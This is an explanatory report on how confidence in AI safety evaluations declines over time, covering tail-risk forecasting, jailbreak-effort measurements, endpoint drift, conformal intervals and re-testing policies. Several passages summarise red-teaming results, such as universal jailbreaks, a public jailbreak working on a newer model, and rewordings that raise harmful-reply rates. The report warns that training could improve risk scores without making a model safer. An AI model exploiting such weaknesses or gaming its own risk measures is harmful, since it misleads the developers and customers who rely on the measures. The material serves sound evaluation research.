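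For example, suppose testers score 1,000 prompts. The tenth most dangerous has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). As the prompts became ten times rarer, the exponent shrank by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The most dangerous of 10,000 prompts should then produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 60. Testers who generated only one reply to each of the original 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no failures.

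The same line also gives a forecast of how many prompts will produce the behaviour routinely, and of the chance that it will happen at least once when each prompt gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one failure. The baseline assumed that all the prompts' scores followed a normal distribution. The study reports average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into factors.

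| Forecast | Average error, Jones and colleagues' method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous prompt | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

For the most dangerous prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so a minority of very large misses must account for the high average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the results for 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

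In most of these tests, the team measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, although a model could give the same information in many other words. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled complete answers, and the average error for the most dangerous prompt was only a factor of 1.5. The probabilities in that test were large enough to measure with a few hundred answers per prompt, which left less room for error.

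Going from 1,000 prompts to a single day of 10 million uses would mean extrapolating by a factor of 10,000, which is further than Jones and colleagues tested. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this directly would be too expensive. They assume that the prompts come from the same source before and after release, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies.

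### A test on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The true value was about 60 times the forecast, even though the second set was only about eight times as large as the first.

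One possible cause is that the line bends, and the most dangerous prompts are worse than the ten highest scores suggest. Another is that the test lacks an entire kind of prompt. If a dangerous kind makes up 1 in 5,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, while 100,000 uses will include about 20. If the scores of this kind are unrelated to those of the other prompts, no method can extrapolate from one to the other.

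Jones and colleagues had another AI model generate their prompts, using a single instruction for each substance. The prompts were probably more alike than prompts from thousands of real people, which may be why the researchers' forecasts were too low only a third of the time. A developer should therefore treat a forecast from such prompts as too optimistic for ordinary users until the developer has checked the method on real conversations.

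Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about three while barely changing the model. They warn that training this way might improve a model's risk scores without making it safer, so developers should also check the model with measurements not used in training.

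### Looking where failures are likely

Researchers can also make failures more common in the test and then correct for this in the results, a method called importance sampling. If a kind of prompt makes up 1% of real use and 50% of the test, each failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

Kim and colleagues used this method on school math problems with names and numbers they could vary. They found that failures were concentrated on a few inputs. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their program learned which values caused failures and tested those more often, which reduced the number of responses needed by a factor of up to 156. Such clusters also make an average failure rate misleading for a customer whose work often involves one of those values.

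Nobody can list the parts of an ordinary conversation in this way, so Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the prompt fixed and study how the replies vary. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to get around the models' refusals. When each model gave only its most probable reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random replies to each request, Llama answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9%.

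Another AI model judged the replies, and its mistakes add up over so many attempts. Even if every reply were safe, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for about 63% of the requests. However, the judge flagged replies for only 17.9% of the requests when testing another model, Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were equally common for every model, they can't explain most of Llama's result.

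To avoid generating 10,000 replies every time, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity so that it refused less often. They weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 replies, while ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many for the same accuracy.

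The team also found that the wording of a request can greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful reply. They had an AI model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. A test that asks a question only one way may be a poor guide to how the model will respond when users ask it in their own words.

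Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of these reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and reported that the predictions were reliable. This was an easy test, because rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups and the second group was only about twice as large. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so developers can use it on their own models, but most outside testers can't.

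In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviours using only a model's replies. Their method works in stages. If 10% of prompts pass a first level of severity, 10% of those pass a second and 10% of those pass a third, the probability of reaching the third is 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 responses, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce excessively long answers. But they built the prompts at random from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method can compare two models under the same conditions, but estimating rates in real use still requires a sample of users' requests.

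### Long tasks and dependent failures

All the formulas above that count clean tests assume that the tests are independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure, but leaves out agents because their memory and tools make one task depend on another.

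Suppose testers watch an agent complete 500 sessions of 200 actions each without a failure. If one wrong assumption can spoil a whole session, they have only 500 independent tests. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in 500, or 0.6% of sessions. Counting all 100,000 actions as separate tests would make the evidence look 200 times stronger than it is.

### Users who search for failures

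Requests are least independent when users deliberately look for a weakness, because they learn from each refusal, try again, and share what works. A prompt that would never appear in a random sample can then quickly become common, so finding no failures on ordinary requests provides almost no evidence about how the model will respond to these users.

The effort needed to find a weakness is more informative here than a failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. But the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

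The effort needed to break a model's safeguards also varies by type of request and by provider. Davies reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He says some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours. He attributes the improvements to companies' work on their safeguards, and found that more capable models were hardly any harder to break. A buyer therefore can't assume that a newer, more capable model will resist attackers for longer.

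These times can't be converted directly into days after release. The institute's testers are specialists, and most users would need longer. But a popular service has many users. If a million people use a model on its first day and 1 in 10,000 of them spends ten minutes trying to break it, those 100 people spend almost 17 hours in total. How much they achieve depends on their skill and on whether they share their results.

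The effort needed to break a model's safeguards can also be measured in money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker more persistent than FAR.AI might still break those two.

Attacks that work on a new model sometimes exist before its release. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, a public jailbreak for the previous model worked unchanged, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026). Low-skill attackers got past the safeguards in 98–100% of attempts in every area tested. Before release, a developer can check for this with little effort by testing the new model against all the attacks known to work on its older ones.

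## Calculating a confidence that falls with lead time

A bank that bought an AI system after a test in September may ask the following March how far it can still rely on the result. A useful answer is a probability or a range that depends on the test's age. The arithmetic is mostly simple, but the inputs are harder to find because the public record of how AI systems change is short.

### The chance that the tested version is still running

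The simplest calculation covers only changes to the served system. It needs a hazard rate λ (lambda), the number of changes expected per year, and a lead time h in years. If a change is equally likely on any day, the chance that none has happened by time h is

S(h) = exp(−λh)

Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of monitoring, an average λ of 0.86 a year. They found none in 6.9 endpoint-years on OpenAI's endpoints, but by the rule of three, the true rate there could still be as high as 3 / 6.9 = 0.43 a year. The table compares these rates with that of Fireworks, whose endpoints changed most often.

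| Lead time | No detected change, average endpoint (0.86 a year) | Fireworks (2.2 a year) | OpenAI, at the upper limit (0.43 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 94% | 84% | 97% |
| 3 months | 81% | 58% | 90% |
| 6 months | 65% | 33% | 81% |
| 12 months | 42% | 11% | 65% |

The last column is deliberately pessimistic. The clean-record formula with Jeffreys' prior gives OpenAI's endpoints a 93% chance of a year without a detected change. Both figures treat the 19 endpoints as independent, although one upgrade to OpenAI's servers could affect all of them at once.

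The average rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 37 events. Chance alone would allow a rate from about 0.6 to 1.2 changes a year, which puts the six-month figure between 55% and 74%. The strict detection rule also leaves out small changes, so the chance that nothing at all has changed is lower than the figures in the table.

Using a single λ also ignores differences between endpoints. Suppose half of them never change and the other half change 1.72 times a year. The average is still 0.86, but 59% of endpoints would go a year without changing, compared with 42% if they all changed at the average rate. An endpoint that went a year unchanged would have an 85% chance of belonging to the stable half, so its expected rate of change should fall. Changes may also come in bursts. Nebius's copy of Hermes 4 405B showed three suspected changes between August and October 2025. At a constant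 rate, that would be unusual for any particular endpoint, but it would not be very surprising for at least one of 189 endpoints.

### From an unchanged system to a claim that still holds

A customer cares less about whether the system has changed than about whether the developer's claim is still true. Let p be the confidence in the claim if nothing has changed, and q the confidence if something has. The overall confidence is

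C(h) = S(h) × p + (1 − S(h)) × q

p is below 100% even on the day of the test, because the test may have been too small or unlike real use. The next table assumes p = 90% and uses the average endpoint's survival rate. The values of p and q are illustrative, not measured.

| Lead time | Confidence if q = 80% | Confidence if q = 60% | Confidence if q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 89% | 88% | 86% |
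| 3 months | 88% | 84% | 78% |
| 6 months | 86% | 79% | 69% |
| 12 months | 84% | 73% | 55% |

The confidence falls towards q rather than zero. Many changes do not affect a given behaviour, so a claim about a changed system is often still true. After a year, the choice of q changes the confidence by 29 percentage points, so a careful estimate of λ is of little use without a careful estimate of q.

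A developer can estimate q by repeating its tests after each update. If a claim survived 6 of the last 10 updates, the estimate is about 60%, although a sample this small would also fit a true value of 30% or 85%. Separate estimates for new weights, new system prompts and new hardware would be better, since moving to different chips is probably less likely to invalidate a claim about honesty than a new round of training is. An outside customer usually can't tell which kind of update occurred and has to use one combined estimate.

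A change can also make a claim more likely to be true. Within two months, the GPT-5 endpoint that Kirgis and colleagues tested became much better at resisting delusional conversations. For a claim that was doubtful from the start, q may therefore be higher than p, in which case confidence would rise with lead time.

### Whether time or events make an evaluation lapse

A natural objection, made in tairc's newsletter article *Version Drift*, is that an evaluation loses its value when nobody can show that the current system is equivalent to the tested one, not merely because time has passed. An evaluation of a tightly controlled system with a pinned model and a fixed prompt might stay valid for a long time, while a consumer assistant with live search and changing instructions would need frequent testing. The article calls how long an evaluation stays valid its half-life, but gives no data for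 calculating one.

Under the survival formula, half of all endpoints will have changed after ln 2 / λ years, which is 9.6 months at the average rate and 3.8 months at Fireworks' rate. This is the half-life of the tested version, and the claim's half-life may be much longer if q is high.

The objection is correct that events, rather than the passage of time, cause an evaluation to fail. But a customer rarely sees those events, so elapsed time is a reasonable stand-in for unreported ones. A town that can't inspect its buried pipes may replace them by age for the same reason, even though corrosion and frost are what damage them.

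It follows that good evidence of no change should restore confidence. Suppose a customer monitors the endpoint, and the monitor would catch a change with probability d. If it has raised no alarm by time h, the chance that nothing has changed is

S(h) / [S(h) + (1 − S(h)) × (1 − d)]

At six months, S is 65%. If the monitor catches 90% of changes, six months without an alarm raise S to 95%. With p = 90% and q = 60%, confidence in the claim then rises from 79% to 88%, the same as four weeks after the test. A monitor that catches only half of changes would raise confidence from 79% to 84%. If an alarm sounds and the change is real, confidence should drop to q at once, no matter how recent the test was.

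The curve is therefore a forecast, and anyone who later learns what happened should update it. A provider that keeps a complete log of its own changes can use the log for past months and needs to estimate λ only for future ones.

Monitoring the endpoint restores only the confidence lost because the endpoint might have changed. It can't show whether new users have arrived or somebody has published a better jailbreak. Some of these changes are too gradual to count as events. In the experiments by Thomas and colleagues, forecast errors grew steadily with age even though the models stayed fixed.

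### Causes that occur together

The survival formula extends to several causes if they are independent. Suppose a claim would lapse if the provider changed the model or if users discovered a new way around its safeguards, and each event has a 65% chance of not happening within six months. The chance that neither happens in that time is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%.

In practice, one event often triggers another. A new model may attract new users, who bring new requests and find new tricks, and the provider may respond by tightening its filters. The chance of avoiding both causes would be 65% if they always occurred together and 30% if they never did. Without information about how the causes are related, a forecaster can only place the chance between 30% and 65%. If they tend to coincide, the chance is between 42% and 65%, so the 42% obtained by multiplying is a cautious estimate.

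Multiplication can understate how bad the outcome will be, because two changes at once may do more damage than either alone, for example if a filter fails in the same week that attackers arrive. In that case, q should be lower for two simultaneous changes than for a single one.

Dependence also matters to anyone who relies on many evaluations. A hospital group might use ten AI tools, each with a 94% chance of staying unchanged for four weeks. If the tools change independently, the chance that at least one changes is 46%. If all ten run on the same endpoint and change together, the chance is 6%, but a change would leave the group with no tested tools. The expected number of changed tools is the same in both cases.

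### Setting a range from past errors

An error curve avoids having to list the causes at all. It needs a record of earlier evaluations, each with a later measurement of the same thing, and it produces a range that widens with lead time:

1. For every earlier evaluation, calculate how far the result was from the value measured one month later, three months later and so on.
2. At each lead time, sort the errors by size. If there are n of them, take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
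3. Add this error to the new result and subtract it to get a 90% range.

For example, suppose a developer has results for 19 earlier models. The rule uses the 18th smallest error, which might be 4 percentage points at one month and 9 points at twelve. If a new model scores 70%, the range is 66–74% at one month and 61–79% at twelve. The developer needs at least nine earlier models to calculate a 90% range, because with eight the rule would still require the ninth smallest error.

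Errors in forecasts of misbehaviour rates are better recorded as factors than as percentage points, because the same percentage-point error can be trivial for a common misbehaviour and much larger than the entire rate of a rare one. With an error factor of 3, a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 gives a range of about 3 to 30 per 100,000.

A curve measured on one task can't safely be applied to another. At a lag of twelve months, Thomas and colleagues found an average error about nine times as large on LiveCodeBench's programming problems as on their other datasets. A company that used the other datasets' curve to predict programming scores would announce a range that was far too narrow. A capability curve also can't safely be used to predict misbehaviour.

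A large number of errors can also make the range look more reliable than it is, because the errors overlap. The change from January to the next January shares eleven months with the change from February to the next February. Two dozen such errors, one starting each month, therefore contain little more information than two or three separate years. If nothing dramatic happened in those years, the range will be too narrow for a year in which something does.

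### Giving old evidence less weight

Someone who has tested a system repeatedly has to decide how much the older results should count. Exponential smoothing updates a running estimate each time a new result arrives:

new estimate = a × latest result + (1 − a) × old estimate

The number a lies between 0 and 1. When a is 1, only the latest result counts, which is the persistence forecast. Suppose four monthly tests give 70%, 66%, 68% and 60%, and a is 0.5. The estimate starts at 70%, moves to 68%, stays there and then falls to 64%. It doesn't fall all the way to 60% because smoothing treats part of the last drop as noise. Persistence would predict 60%, and the plain average of all four results is 66%.

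Counts of rare failures need a different version, because a month with no failures doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. One approach starts from the formula Williams and colleagues used, (K + ½) / (N + 1) for K failures in N responses. It comes from a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible failure rate is. To discount old evidence, the evaluator multiplies K and N by the same fraction for each period that passes, then adds any new results.

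Say a model fails 4 times in 10,000 tests, and the tester halves the weight of old evidence every three months. The table shows how the estimate changes over six months.

| Evidence | Counts used | Estimated rate per 100,000 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the test | 4 in 10,000 | 45 | 14 to 95 |
| Six months later, no new tests | 1 in 2,500 | 60 | 4 to 187 |

The range is now about twice as wide because the old test counts as only 2,500 responses. If the tester then runs 2,500 new tests and sees 3 failures, the combined count is 4 in 5,000 and the estimate is 90 per 100,000. Without discounting, the combined count would be 7 in 12,500 and the estimate would be 60 per 100,000, which would largely hide the recent increase.

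Choosing the discount means judging how quickly the system changes, and a bad choice can make the estimate implausible. After two years without new tests, the counts in this example shrink to 0.016 failures in 39 responses. The formula then gives a rate of about 1,290 per 100,000, nearly 30 times the original estimate, although nobody has seen another failure. The estimate rises because it moves towards the centre of Jeffreys' prior, which is 50%. A tester who discounts heavily should replace that prior with one based on the failure rates of earlier models, so that the estimate moves towards a plausible rate.

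### How the forecasting methods compare

Thomas and colleagues tested several of these methods on their dated benchmarks. Each method used only a model's scores on earlier material to predict its score for the next month or year. Chronos-2, the most elaborate method, is a large model pretrained on many kinds of time series. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Next year, 12 datasets | Next month, 10 datasets | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
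|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

The average of all earlier scores, which most benchmarks report, came last every time. Measured against persistence, Chronos-2 had a skill of 3% for yearly forecasts, 23% for monthly ones and −4% on LiveCodeBench. Monthly scores contain more random variation than yearly ones, which probably explains why methods that average over several months gained most on monthly forecasts. Exponential smoothing, which can be calculated in one line of a spreadsheet, was almost as good as Chronos-2 at predicting the next month.

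A method with a smaller average error can still be worse at picking the best model, as persistence was compared with the historical average at monthly resolution. All 19 models shared many of the errors, as happens when one month's questions are unusually hard, and a shared error can't change the models' order. Removing the shared part cut persistence's advantage in monthly error from 19.8% to 3.3%, and Chronos-2's from 38.2% to 23.3%. For yearly choices, both methods roughly halved the number of times the chosen model was more than two points worse than the best one.

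These forecasts needed an unbroken history of at least 12 months or five years. A tester can build such a history for a brand-new model in an afternoon by running the model on old material with known dates, but can't do the same for its behaviour with real users. The comparison also covers only forecasts of the next period, so it doesn't show which method would predict best six or twelve months ahead.

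### Choosing how much of the past to use

Evaluators can also handle old evidence by using only the results from a recent window. If the window is short, it contains few results, so chance has a large effect. Lengthening it adds results, but some of them describe a system or a mix of users that no longer exists.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, give a method for choosing the window from the data. For each possible window, they calculate a margin for chance and compare the window's average with those of all shorter windows. If the gap is larger than chance can explain, they count the excess as a sign that the older data are out of date. They choose the window with the smallest sum of margin and excess.

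The following example simplifies their formula for the chance margin. An operator checks 1,000 responses a week and finds these failure rates:

| Window | Failure rate | Margin for chance | Excess gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | 2.0% | 0.9 points | 0 | 0.9 |
| Last 4 weeks | 2.2% | 0.5 points | 0 | 0.5 |
| Last 16 weeks | 3.5% | 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 0.8 |

The 16-week average is 1.3 points above the 4-week average, and the two chance margins together account for only 0.8 points of that difference. The remaining 0.5 points suggest the rate was higher in the past. The method therefore uses the 4-week average, which gives an estimate of 2.2%.

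Han and colleagues prove that the chosen window is nearly as good as the best one, even though choosing it doesn't require knowing how fast the quantity is changing. They also show that if the quantity drifts steadily by at most Δ per period, with one observation per period, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the resulting error to Δ^(1/3). When drift becomes eight times as fast, the best window is therefore a quarter as long and the error doubles.

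In their experiments, no fixed window suited every task. The share of machine-learning papers about deep learning changed slowly, and windows of 64 or 256 weeks were best for estimating it, while a one-week window had more than three times the error. Apartment prices in Dubai changed abruptly, so windows of up to 16 months did well and longer ones were about 30% worse. The adaptive method came close to the best fixed window for prices but did somewhat worse than it for the papers.

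The method estimates a model's current error, which gives a forecast a better starting point, but it doesn't predict how much that error will change over the next six months. The researchers leave seasonal patterns and trends to future work.

### Prediction intervals when conditions drift

The rule for picking the 18th smallest of 19 errors comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn past errors into intervals. The next result is guaranteed to fall inside the interval at least 90% of the time, whatever model produced the forecast. This guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. Drift breaks this condition because it makes recent errors differ from old ones.

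*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives each past error a weight that shrinks with age. For example, an error one step old gets a weight of ρ and an error two steps old gets ρ², where ρ is slightly below 1. The interval must then cover 90% of the total weight. The next error is still unknown, so it counts as infinitely large and has a weight of 1.

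They also calculate how much of the promised 90% drift can take away. Let ε be the most that the probability of any event can change in one step. If the observations are independent, the loss is at most

2ε / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the loss is at most 2 percentage points, so the interval is right at least 88% of the time. This result concerns the next step, but the same argument extends to a forecast h steps ahead. Every past error is then h − 1 steps further away, which adds at most 2ε(h − 1) to the loss. If a step is a day, a forecast 180 days ahead could lose another 3.6 points, which lowers the guaranteed confidence to about 84%. A customer could read the guaranteed confidence at each lead time off a chart, provided that somebody can justify the value of ε.

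The guarantee is much weaker after a sudden change. If everything changed k steps ago, the loss can be as large as ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, the guaranteed confidence is 53% after 100 steps and recovers to 85% after 300. These are worst cases, and the real loss may be far smaller.

Discounting old errors faster reduces the loss but leaves less evidence. With ρ = 0.99, even an endless record provides only as much evidence as about 200 equally weighted errors. With ρ = 0.9, the past weights add up to at most 9, so the unknown next error always has over 10% of the total weight and a 90% interval is infinitely wide. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that when the effective sample is small, the real coverage can also vary widely between datasets.

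Barber and colleagues tried the method on electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. Ordinary conformal intervals, aimed at 90%, contained the true value 85.2% of the time, with most of the misses during a noisy stretch in the middle. Weighted intervals reached 89.0% but were 7% wider. When the researchers also gave recent data more weight in the forecasting model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were 7% narrower than the ordinary ones. When they shuffled the dates, which removes drift, all three versions had coverage close to 90%.

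That experiment had 3,444 time points, and few AI developers have a comparable record of past evaluations. The method also works poorly for rare events, because the loss is added to the error rate. If a developer wants a limit that the actual result exceeds only 0.1% of the time, a possible loss of 2 percentage points means the result could exceed it 2.1% of the time. Barber and colleagues also point out that if the future does not resemble the past at all, no method can guarantee anything without further assumptions.

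### Correcting the interval as results arrive

Forecasters who learn the outcome of every prediction can do without an assumption about drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after each result:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ)

Here α is the intended miss rate, such as 10%, and αₜ sets the width of the current interval, with a lower αₜ giving a wider interval. The term missₜ is 1 if the result fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of each correction. With α at 10% and their choice of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

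They prove that the average miss rate approaches 10% over a long period, even if an opponent chooses the data. If the setting starts at 0.1, the average miss rate after T results is within 181/T of the target. They tested the method on the volatility of 12 share prices, and it worked well for all of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when intervals with a fixed setting failed.

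The guarantee concerns the average over time, so the intervals can still be wrong many times in a row after a sudden change. To be sure of an average within one percentage point of the target, a forecaster also needs 18,100 results, which is about two years of hourly measurements or 50 years of daily ones. A larger γ reduces the number of results needed but makes the interval swing between too narrow and too wide. A follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives a stronger short-term guarantee that no longer requires knowing the size of the drift.

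The method cannot correct itself without feedback. An operator who measures misbehaviour in real conversations every day could use it for forecasts one day ahead. For a forecast six months ahead, the first correction comes after six months, when the provider may have replaced the model. A developer that makes two such forecasts a year would have ten results after five years, and the guarantee would still allow any miss rate from 0 to 100%. A customer who sees no outcomes has to rely on past errors from elsewhere and an assumption about drift.

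### Scoring forecasts at each lead time

All these methods produce numerical forecasts that can be scored against later events. Forecasters have to record their forecasts in advance for several dates, such as four weeks, three months, six months and a year after the test, and score each lead time separately. Averaging all the scores together could hide poor long-range forecasts among many easy short-range ones.

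For a claim that either holds or fails, a common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better. Suppose claims hold as often as the earlier example with q = 60% predicts, which is 88% of the time at four weeks and 73% at twelve months. A forecaster who always says 88% does as well as anyone at four weeks. At twelve months, that forecaster has an expected score of 0.222, while one who says 73% has an expected score of 0.199. By the usual formula, lowering the confidence with lead time gives a skill score of about 11%.

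The Brier score can be split into calibration and a second part that measures how well the forecasts separate claims that hold from claims that fail. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) does this by sorting forecasts into ten groups by stated probability. The split matters because a forecaster who gives every claim the average probability for its age would be well calibrated but unable to tell which claims of the same age are more likely to fail.

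Predicted misbehaviour rates need a different score. Williams and colleagues registered a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the rate they actually believe. The team also measured errors as factors, which are easier to read but less suited to statistical tests, so they used them only for description.

Weather researchers already break down scores this way, and have found that the best model can depend on lead time. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) compares a conventional physics-based model with several AI models. The physics-based model was generally best at telling extreme from ordinary conditions at short lead times, while Aurora, an AI model, was best at longer ones. The study also shows the danger of scoring only the occasions when an extreme event happened, because a forecaster can then do well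 by predicting an extreme every time. Judging AI evaluators only after a scandal would similarly give them an incentive to predict disaster for every model.

A scorer would need about 120 claims at the same lead time to tell a true success rate of 88% from one of 79% with reasonable confidence. A developer that makes 20 claims per model would have to wait for six models, or more if claims about the same model tend to fail together. Some outcomes will also be missing because developers withdraw models or change them in response to a problem. If the scorer drops those cases, models will look more stable than they were, so the forecast should state beforehand how missing outcomes will be counted.

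The GPT-5.4 forecasts by Williams and colleagues are the clearest example of published, scored predictions of how AI models behave. But they cover only one two-week window, so they can't show how quickly accuracy declines. Other research forecasts a model's behaviour but doesn't involve lead time. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), for example, tries to predict from a single run how consistent a model's answer would be if someone asked again. OpenAI could start an error curve for behaviour by using the same graders on GPT-5.4's conversations from later months and scoring the forecasts it registered in March 2026 against each month.

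## Expiry dates, re-testing and monitoring in practice

Most institutions set rules for when someone has to test or report again, rather than calculating how confidence in an evaluation falls with time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the elements that developers' policies share. The rules follow three designs, and many institutions combine them.

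| Design | When testers test again | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | After a set time, such as six months | A change on the day after a test can go unexamined until the next one |
| Trigger | After an event, such as new weights, a new tool or a gain in capability | Somebody has to notice the event and decide that it counts |
| Continuous measurement | All the time, on live use or with automatic tests | Live use contains few examples of rare failures |

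The earlier figures on endpoints give a rough idea of how much testing at fixed intervals would miss. At the average rate of 0.86 detected changes a year, an endpoint tested every six months would spend about 19% of its time running an untested version. Testing every three months would reduce this to 10%, and testing monthly to 3.5%.

More frequent testing leaves less time for each test. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Tests with some manual work also take one to two weeks. The deepest assessments, which include full expert attacks on the model, can take several weeks. A team that tests every three months and needs two weeks per round would spend eight weeks a year on one system.

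Re-testing only after a trigger event avoids this effort when nothing has happened. The institute suggests re-testing when a model exceeds the previous state of the art, when its developer changes the system significantly, and when outside developments give users new abilities. System changes include adding web search, a longer context window or the option to fine-tune. Outside developments include new agent software and new ways around safeguards. These will not appear in a developer's release log, so somebody has to watch for them.

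### Anthropic's rules

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026, combines a fixed interval with triggers. The interval applies to Risk Reports, which assess the catastrophic risks from the company's models together: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, so just before a new report comes out, the latest one may describe the company as it was seven months earlier.

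Two events require Anthropic to publish an analysis of a single model between reports:

- It publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has publicly analysed.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

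Both triggers depend on Anthropic's own judgement, and the policy gives no number for "significantly". The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, which may be some time after its staff begin using the model. The policy sets a date for replacing a Risk Report but doesn't require Anthropic to withdraw a model when its report becomes old.

An earlier version of the policy, in force from October 2024, required Anthropic to repeat its comprehensive assessment after "4× Effective Compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently the training uses it. The time limit had been three months, but Anthropic found that this made its teams test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of evaluations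 finished three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which GPT-3's users had discovered four years earlier.

A compute trigger has an advantage over a fixed interval because it comes sooner when progress speeds up. In an example in the current policy, computation and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold and would reach the old fourfold limit in 7.6 months. If progress doubled in speed, as the policy defines it, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and reach the limit in 3.8 months. With a fixed six-month interval, the models would change twice as much between reports.

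The August 2026 Risk Report shows how this can matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing. By the end of November, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). On the six-month schedule alone, the next Risk Report could come as late as February 2027.

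### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

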